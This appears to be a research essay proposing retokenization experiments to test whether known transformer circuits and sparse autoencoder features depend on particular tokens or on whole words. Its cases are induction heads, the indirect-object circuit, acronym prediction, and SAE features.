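The closest existing test changed the wording of the IOI prompts. Nainani and colleagues searched for the circuit again on prompts that mention "Mary" two or three times, and recovered every head in the original circuit. The new circuits had 92% and 85% edge overlap with the original, and the additional edges came from the added words. If retokenization has a similar effect, searching again on prompts with split names should find the same heads, with extra edges from the name fragments.

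Circuit studies still tend to filter out words that are split into several tokens. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examines what models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they have memorized. It keeps a prompt only if the memorized answer and the competing answer are both single tokens. Questions about which sport an athlete plays make up 70% of the remaining prompts for Llama and Qwen and 61% for Gemma, so the study found its circuits mostly using questions about sport.

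### Two kinds of copying head

Copying is the best case to start with because researchers have identified one mechanism that seems to follow tokens and another that seems to follow words. Feucht and colleagues used a patching experiment to separate token induction heads from concept induction heads in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The clean prompt starts with random tokens followed by a multi-token word or name, such as "waxwing", which splits into [w, ax, wing]. After a line break, the same random tokens repeat, followed by "w". A model that copies should predict "ax". The corrupted prompt has different random tokens in its first half, so the model has nothing to copy.

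The researchers take one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the clean run, and insert it at the same position in the corrupted run. If c₁ and c₂ are the word's first two tokens, the head's concept copying score is the average over 1,024 words and names of

P(c₂ | patched) − P(c₂ | corrupted).

At this position, a head that copies only the next token would carry "w", which the prompt already supplies. If the patch makes "ax" more likely, the head is probably carrying more of the word. The token copying score uses the same procedure with random tokens in place of the word, and measures how much the probability of the first random token rises.

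Some heads also raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence, but the largest of these effects was at most a third as large as the largest effect on real words. Concept heads therefore seem to copy meaningful units, not just several tokens at once. The two scores were uncorrelated across heads, and the top-ranked heads of each kind overlapped little. Concept heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers.

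Attention patterns support the distinction less strongly. In Llama-2-7b, heads with high token copying scores tended to attend to the next token to be copied (a correlation of 0.63), and those with high concept copying scores tended to attend to the end of the word (0.44). Some heads did both. Head 11.2 (head 2 of layer 11, counting both from 0) had the third-highest token copying score but also attended to the ends of words.

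In the ablation experiment, each prompt listed ten words and then began a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise changed them. The researchers tested 1,024 prompts per task, replacing the output of the top-ranked heads at every position with its average over unrelated documents. In Llama-2-7b, tasks about meaning depended on the concept heads, and copying random tokens depended on the token heads. Either kind of head was enough to copy English words. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

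### What retokenization should do to each kind

Unlike most circuit studies, these experiments include many multi-token words, but both copies of a word always have the same canonical tokens. Retokenization can give the two copies different tokens. A token induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies whatever followed it, so it works only when the two passages share tokens. A concept induction head should require only a usable representation of the word.

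| First passage | Second passage | Token induction heads | Concept induction heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, split | English, split the same way | should copy | should copy words that the model rebuilds |
| English, split | English, canonical | should fail on the split words | should copy words that the model rebuilds |
| Random tokens, split | The same tokens, whole | should fail | should help little |

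Token heads are a leading example of a tokenizer-bound mechanism, but they should persist if the researcher splits both passages the same way, because they depend only on the fragments repeating in the same order. Any circuit that compares two parts of a prompt could pass a consistent retokenization for the same reason, so the test should also include passages that are split differently from each other.

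Splitting the two passages differently should also remove the redundancy between concept heads and token heads in ordinary copying. If the first passage is split and the second is tokenized canonically, ablating the concept heads should reduce copying sharply, and much more than ablating the token heads. OLMo-2-7B is convenient for this test because Feucht and colleagues found both kinds of head in its base version, and Jain and colleagues found that, in every layer but the last, its hidden states become less sensitive to retokenization during pretraining.

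If ablating the token heads also stops this copying, they are probably using tokens that earlier layers rebuilt. This is plausible because many token heads are late in the network, and Yang and colleagues found that models rebuild canonical tokens even from single characters. If copying survives each ablation separately, either route might be able to replace the other, so the researcher should ablate both together.

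Retokenization also allows a more precise test, because it turns single-token words into multi-token ones with several possible splits. The concept copying score should be higher for splits that the model rebuilds well, such as [po, or], than for ones it rebuilds badly, such as [err, or], while the token copying score should hardly differ between them. However, the concept copying score uses the probability of the second fragment. A head could carry "poor" successfully while the model gave "or" little probability, because that pair of tokens rarely or never appeared in training. The researcher should also measure how much the head attends to the word by adding up the attention over its fragments.

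Another experiment would interfere with detokenization directly. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* traces much of the early exchange between fragments in Llama-2-7B to heads 24, 27 and 28 of layer 1. Patching these three heads closed 39% of the gap between a badly rebuilt word and a well rebuilt one, while patching the whole layer's attention closed 53%. If concept heads depend on rebuilt words, disabling the three heads should make concept heads copy split words much less, with a much smaller effect on single-token words. Token heads should still copy passages that have the same split.

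*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) offers a way to examine the hidden states that the heads read. An attention head's OV matrix determines what it copies from a position it attends to. The paper adds up the OV matrices of the top concept heads to make a "concept lens", and does the same for the token heads to make a "token lens". Applying the concept lens to a hidden state brings out the word's meaning, while applying the token lens brings out its written form.

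A researcher could apply both lenses to the state at "John" and to the state at the last fragment of [J, ohn]. If the concept lens gives similar vectors and the token lens gives different ones, the two states share a meaning but not a token. If both lenses give similar vectors, the model has probably rebuilt the token, and later heads behaving the same way after retokenization would not show whether they use meaning or form. The researcher would also need to compare these similarities with those between different names, since two names may look alike through the concept lens.

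### How the indirect-object circuit works

Wang and colleagues divide the 26 heads of the IOI circuit into seven classes, five of which carry out the main steps. The table shows their roles in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | Proposed job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name repeats, and where it first appeared |
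| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | copy the name to the next position |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | the names, mainly "Mary" | copy the name to the output |

The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and the backup name movers.

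The evidence for the name movers is strong on the original prompts. On average, these heads give "Mary" 59% of their attention. Wang and colleagues also took the state at each name after the first MLP layer and calculated what a name mover would write if it attended only to that position. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But each name in these tests was a single token, so the results could come from heads that copy tokens or from heads that copy names.

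### Splitting one mention, or both

The duplicate-token and induction heads have to match the second "John" with the first. They might do this by comparing the supplied tokens or by comparing names that the model has rebuilt from them. Whether a test can tell the difference depends on which mentions it splits.

| What the researcher splits | If the heads match supplied tokens | If they match rebuilt names |
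| --- | --- | --- |
| Second "John" only | they miss the repetition | they find it |
| First "John" only | they miss the repetition | they find it |
| Both, as [J, ohn] | they find it | they find it |
| One as [J, ohn], the other as [Jo, hn] | they miss the repetition | they find it |

The third row is a useful control, although it cannot separate the hypotheses. It has two split names, so if the circuit works there but fails when the splits differ, unfamiliar fragments alone are unlikely to be the cause of the failure.

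The order of the layers suggests that the matching will fail. Counting from 0, GPT-2 small has a duplicate-token head in layer 3, the induction heads that Nainani and colleagues examined are in layer 5, and the main name movers are in layers 9 and 10. If GPT-2 small takes until about layer 7 to rebuild a split name, as GPT-2 Large and XL do, these duplicate-token and induction heads run too early to use the rebuilt name, but the name movers run late enough.

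On this prediction, splitting only the second "John" would leave the name movers able to copy names but without a signal about which one to avoid. They would divide their attention between "Mary" and "John", and the logit difference would fall toward zero. That drop would not show that every part of the circuit is tokenizer-bound. To test whether only the detection of the repetition failed, the researcher could take the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads at "John" in a canonical run and insert them at "ohn". If the name movers then attend mainly to "Mary" again, the split had disrupted that detection. This works best when the first "John" stays whole, because it then has the same position in both runs.

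Splitting "Mary" tests the name movers more directly. If they copy a rebuilt name, they should attend mainly to "ary" in [M, ary] and raise the score of the single token "Mary". If they copy supplied tokens, they should raise the score of "M" or "ary". Because the model could still produce the right name in two steps, "M" and then "ary", the metric has to cover the whole name. Sun calls scoring the whole name joint-token patching, and scoring one step at a time next-token patching. The researcher should also repeat the earlier copying calculation with the state after each layer, because the state after the first MLP layer may not yet contain the complete name.

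How the researcher isolates the circuit can also affect the result. Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads but left all the MLP layers active. If retokenization splits "John" into "J" and "ohn", the MLP layers could still help rebuild the name, but the ablated early heads outside the circuit could not move information from "J" to "ohn". Keeping the early attention layers active avoids this problem but also restores any repetition detectors in those layers.

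The order of the names matters too. Haklay and colleagues treat prompts that start with "Mary and John" separately from ones that start with "John and Mary", because the word after the first "John" has its own role in the circuit, and that word is "went" in the first kind of prompt and "and" in the second.

### The difficulty with GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small may be a poor model for this test. It dates from 2019 and is far smaller than the base models that Zheng and colleagues found could understand retokenized text but not continue it fluently. It helps that IOI only requires the model to produce a name.

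The baseline also depends on how the researcher counts a correct answer. Wang and colleagues report that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, although the right name's probability averages only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The lower figure may come from different prompts or from a stricter measure, such as requiring the right name to be the model's top prediction. Retention is meaningful only if the canonical and retokenized runs use the same measure and templates.

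If GPT-2 small fails the task even when the researcher splits only one name, tests of individual heads can still be informative. For example, the researcher can check whether a duplicate-token head attends from "hn" in one split of "John" to "ohn" in another, regardless of the model's answer. To test the whole circuit, the researcher would need a model that passes the performance check and would first have to find an IOI circuit in it on canonical prompts. The result would apply to that model's circuit and would not establish how GPT-2 small does the task.

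### Acronyms built from separate letters

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (", which GPT-2 small should complete with "CKL". They found a circuit of eight attention heads. When they ablated the other heads, the model did the task slightly better. Four of the eight, which they call letter movers, attend to the start of the relevant word and copy its capital letter. The other four pass along information about the previous word, which helps the letter movers find the next one.

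The choice of prompts made this copying possible. Each noun had to split into exactly two tokens, the first containing only a space and the capital letter, as in [ C, ane], and 381 of 6,775 common nouns qualified. Each acronym had to consist of three single-letter tokens, and 2,740 of the 17,576 possible combinations did. The researchers then excluded acronyms containing X, Q or U because few nouns start with those letters, which left 1,154 acronyms.

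All these splits are canonical, so the prompts are tokenized as they normally would be. But the circuit did not need to identify "C" as the first letter of a longer token, because the letter was already a separate token. The paper's first example, turning "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO", probably does require this, since GPT-2's tokenizer keeps such common words whole. The eight heads may therefore explain how GPT-2 copies initial letters that have their own tokens, but only part of how it forms acronyms in general.

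Retokenization could test this by moving the token boundary that follows the initial letter. If GPT-2's vocabulary contains " Can", a researcher can replace [ C, ane] with [ Can, e]. The text and number of tokens stay the same, but "C" is no longer a separate token. If the letter movers still promote "C", they can use spelling information from inside a longer token. If they fail but the model still gives the right acronym, the model must have another way to find the letter.

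García-Carrasco and colleagues found the MLP layers unimportant for the original prompts, as they expected for a task that mostly moves letters between positions. Recalling how the token " Can" starts is a different task, and the MLP layers may contribute to it, so the researcher should repeat the patching experiment on these layers with the new boundary.

The opposite change, splitting common words that are normally single tokens, would extend the circuit to those words. For example, splitting "Chief" into [ C, hief] gives it the same token layout as the original nouns. If the eight heads explain the model's behaviour on the split words but not on the whole ones, the circuit depends on that layout.

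A split that keeps the first letter as a separate token, such as [ C, an, e], should do little damage. García-Carrasco and colleagues got the same results with made-up words consisting of a capital letter and one to three random lowercase tokens. This is useful evidence because extra tokens could have disrupted the position information that the letter movers use, which they get mainly from how attention spreads over the preceding tokens. However, all the made-up words kept the capital letter as a separate token, so the experiment did not test whether the circuit depends on that token, which seems the most likely dependence.

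The circuit may also depend on how the letters already written in the answer are tokenized. To predict the third letter, it uses the second to determine which word comes next. If the vocabulary has a single token for the first two letters, the researcher can supply that token and check whether the letter movers still attend to the third word.

### Features that respond to particular tokens

Many features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn seem to respond to particular tokens. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and estimated that 35–45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. In layer 8, 76% of features activated on at least one token when it appeared with no text before it.

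Their explanation is that a few short token sequences are far more common than the rest in the training text, so an SAE can reduce its error by memorizing them. Recent tokens also strongly influence the model's activations. When the researchers gave GPT-2 small only the last three tokens of a text, its hidden state was usually close to the one the full text produced. After retokenization, three tokens may cover only one word, so features that depend on the last few tokens could change even if they don't respond to the split word itself.

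In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that appear to detect reasoning. For each model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens, such as "wait", into ordinary text. This significantly increased the activation of 45–90% of the features, depending on the setting.

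That range includes small effects, and each feature is labeled according to the token-insertion method that affected it most. The share with a large effect, at least 0.8 standard deviations, was 23–66% in the main results. Both ranges describe features selected for their association with reasoning text, so they don't apply to all SAE features. Ma and colleagues also examined 248 features that token insertion did not explain. They used a language model to find counterexamples for all 248, either non-reasoning text that activated the feature or reworded reasoning text that no longer activated it.

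Inserting "wait" tests whether the token can activate a feature without any reasoning. Retokenization allows the reverse test, since splitting "wait" into [w, ait] removes the token but keeps the word. If the feature stops responding, it may depend on the single token. If it still responds, it may depend on the word rather than on reasoning.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that help with this last distinction. A feature for changing a plan should respond to "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", even though the sentence doesn't contain "wait", and should not respond to "Please wait by the entrance", however the researcher splits "wait" into tokens.

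Retokenization might also make a feature respond where it previously did not. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes an SAE feature that responds to tokens starting with "S" but not to " short". Another feature, which responds to variants of "short", has absorbed the information about the first letter. Splitting the word as [ s, hort] could stop the "short" feature from responding at the first fragment and allow the "starts with S" feature to respond. This change would come from how the SAE divides information among its features, so it would not show that the model had failed to represent the first letter under the original tokenization.

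### Reading a feature on a split word

To compare features across segmentations, researchers have to match tokens to the same stretch of text. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) assigns a token to a word if they share any characters, a rule that also works for retokenized text. The study then uses the features at the word's leftmost token, which is a poor choice for an artificially split word. At "po" in [po, or], the model has not yet processed the rest of "poor", so there is no reason to expect a feature for the whole word to activate.

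A natural first step is to compare each feature's activation at the last fragment, "or", with its activation at the single token "poor". This comparison can miss features that respond at earlier or later tokens.

Pooling combines a feature's activations over all the word's fragments. Taking the maximum detects a response at any fragment, but it gives a split word more chances to activate the feature. Taking the mean avoids this bias but can dilute a real response. If a feature has an activation of 8 at the last of four fragments and 0 at the others, the mean is 2, even though its activation on the canonical word may also be 8. Reporting the last fragment, the maximum and the mean together is safer than choosing whichever gives the best match.

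Pooling before running the SAE can also give a different result from pooling afterward. For example, if a feature responds only when its score is above 1, and two fragments have scores of 0.2 and 1.4, running the SAE first gives activations of 0 and 1.4, with a mean of 0.7. Averaging the hidden states first gives a score of 0.8, so the feature doesn't respond.

*Beyond Token Scale* trained SAEs on averages over 32 to 512 tokens. In random samples of 1,000 features, 34.8% of those from the best of these methods represented high-level concepts, compared with 17.2% of those from a standard token-level SAE. Features learned from such averages should be less sensitive to how any one word is split. However, a word split into six tokens has six times the weight of a single-token word in a simple average, so researchers should average within each word first. Because these SAEs were trained on whole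 passages, their response to the average of two fragments would be hard to interpret.

When a segmentation crosses canonical boundaries, individual tokens may have no counterpart. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) solves a similar problem for different tokenizers by finding the shortest stretches of text that begin and end at token boundaries in every tokenizer. For [Tok, ens] and [Tok, en, s], these are "Tok" and "ens". For [Tok, ens] and [To, ken, s], the only such stretch is the whole word. The paper adds up what attention carries from each stretch, and a researcher could pool features over the same stretches.

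A useful test counts false alarms as well as missed words. To test a feature that seems to detect names, a researcher would split names and other words in similar ways. If the feature responds to 90% of the names but also to 85% of the other words, it is probably responding to the splitting. Some of the other words should also share a fragment with the names, to help distinguish a feature for "ohn" from one for "John".

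Suppose a linear probe trained on canonical text identifies names correctly but fails at the last fragment of split names. The researcher should then train a second probe on retokenized text and test it on words not in its training set. If the second probe succeeds, the information is still present but in a different form. If it also fails, the model may have lost the information, or may store it in a form or position that the probe cannot read.

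### When the SAE itself fails

An SAE trained only on canonical text may describe retokenized activations badly even if the model processes the text well. Dooms and Wilhelm found that SAEs reconstruct rare tokens less accurately than common ones. Retokenization produces many token pairs that rarely occur in ordinary text, so it probably causes the same problem. Jain and colleagues found that retokenization shifts the hidden states of even a fully trained model. Such a shift might push an SAE feature below its threshold even if later layers can tolerate it.

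The researcher can test for this by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much the model's predictions get worse. Dooms and Wilhelm use the relative increase in the loss, which is the average surprisal of the correct next token:

(loss with the reconstruction − original loss) / original loss.

Each percentage increase in loss should be relative to the original loss for the same segmentation. For example, if the SAE raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.15 on canonical text (5%) and from 4.0 to 5.0 on retokenized text (25%), it is much less accurate on the retokenized text, and a feature's failure to respond there is weak evidence about the model.

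If the reconstruction is poor, the researcher can look at the feature's score before the threshold is applied. A score just below the threshold suggests that the feature is weaker, not absent. The researcher can also use a separate set of words to calculate the average shift that retokenization causes at the last fragment, then subtract that shift before running the SAE. If this restores the feature, a general effect of retokenization was suppressing it. The feature must stay inactive on unrelated words after the correction, because otherwise the correction may be activating it everywhere.

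Tokenized SAEs, proposed by Dooms and Wilhelm, add a stored vector for the current token to the reconstruction, which leaves the features free to represent other information. Fewer than 5% of these features responded to any single token in isolation. When a word is split as [J, ohn], however, the stored vector at the last position is for "ohn", not "John". The features were trained alongside the stored vectors on canonically tokenized text, so the reconstruction may be worse on split words even though fewer features depend on tokens.

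Training a new SAE on varied segmentations should improve reconstruction, but the new SAE's features may not correspond to the old ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. Many features appeared in nearly every SAE, but others appeared in almost none. Automatic explanations mentioned a "substring" for 38.9% of the unstable features and 11.3% of the stable ones.

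The researcher should therefore use one SAE for both segmentations, and can train it on a mixture of the two. If one SAE is trained on canonical text and another on retokenized text, the differences between them should not all be treated as effects of retokenization. Before testing a feature, it is also worth checking that it reappears under other random seeds. Unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction, and many respond to spelling or punctuation, so losing one on a split word is weak evidence that the model represents that word differently.
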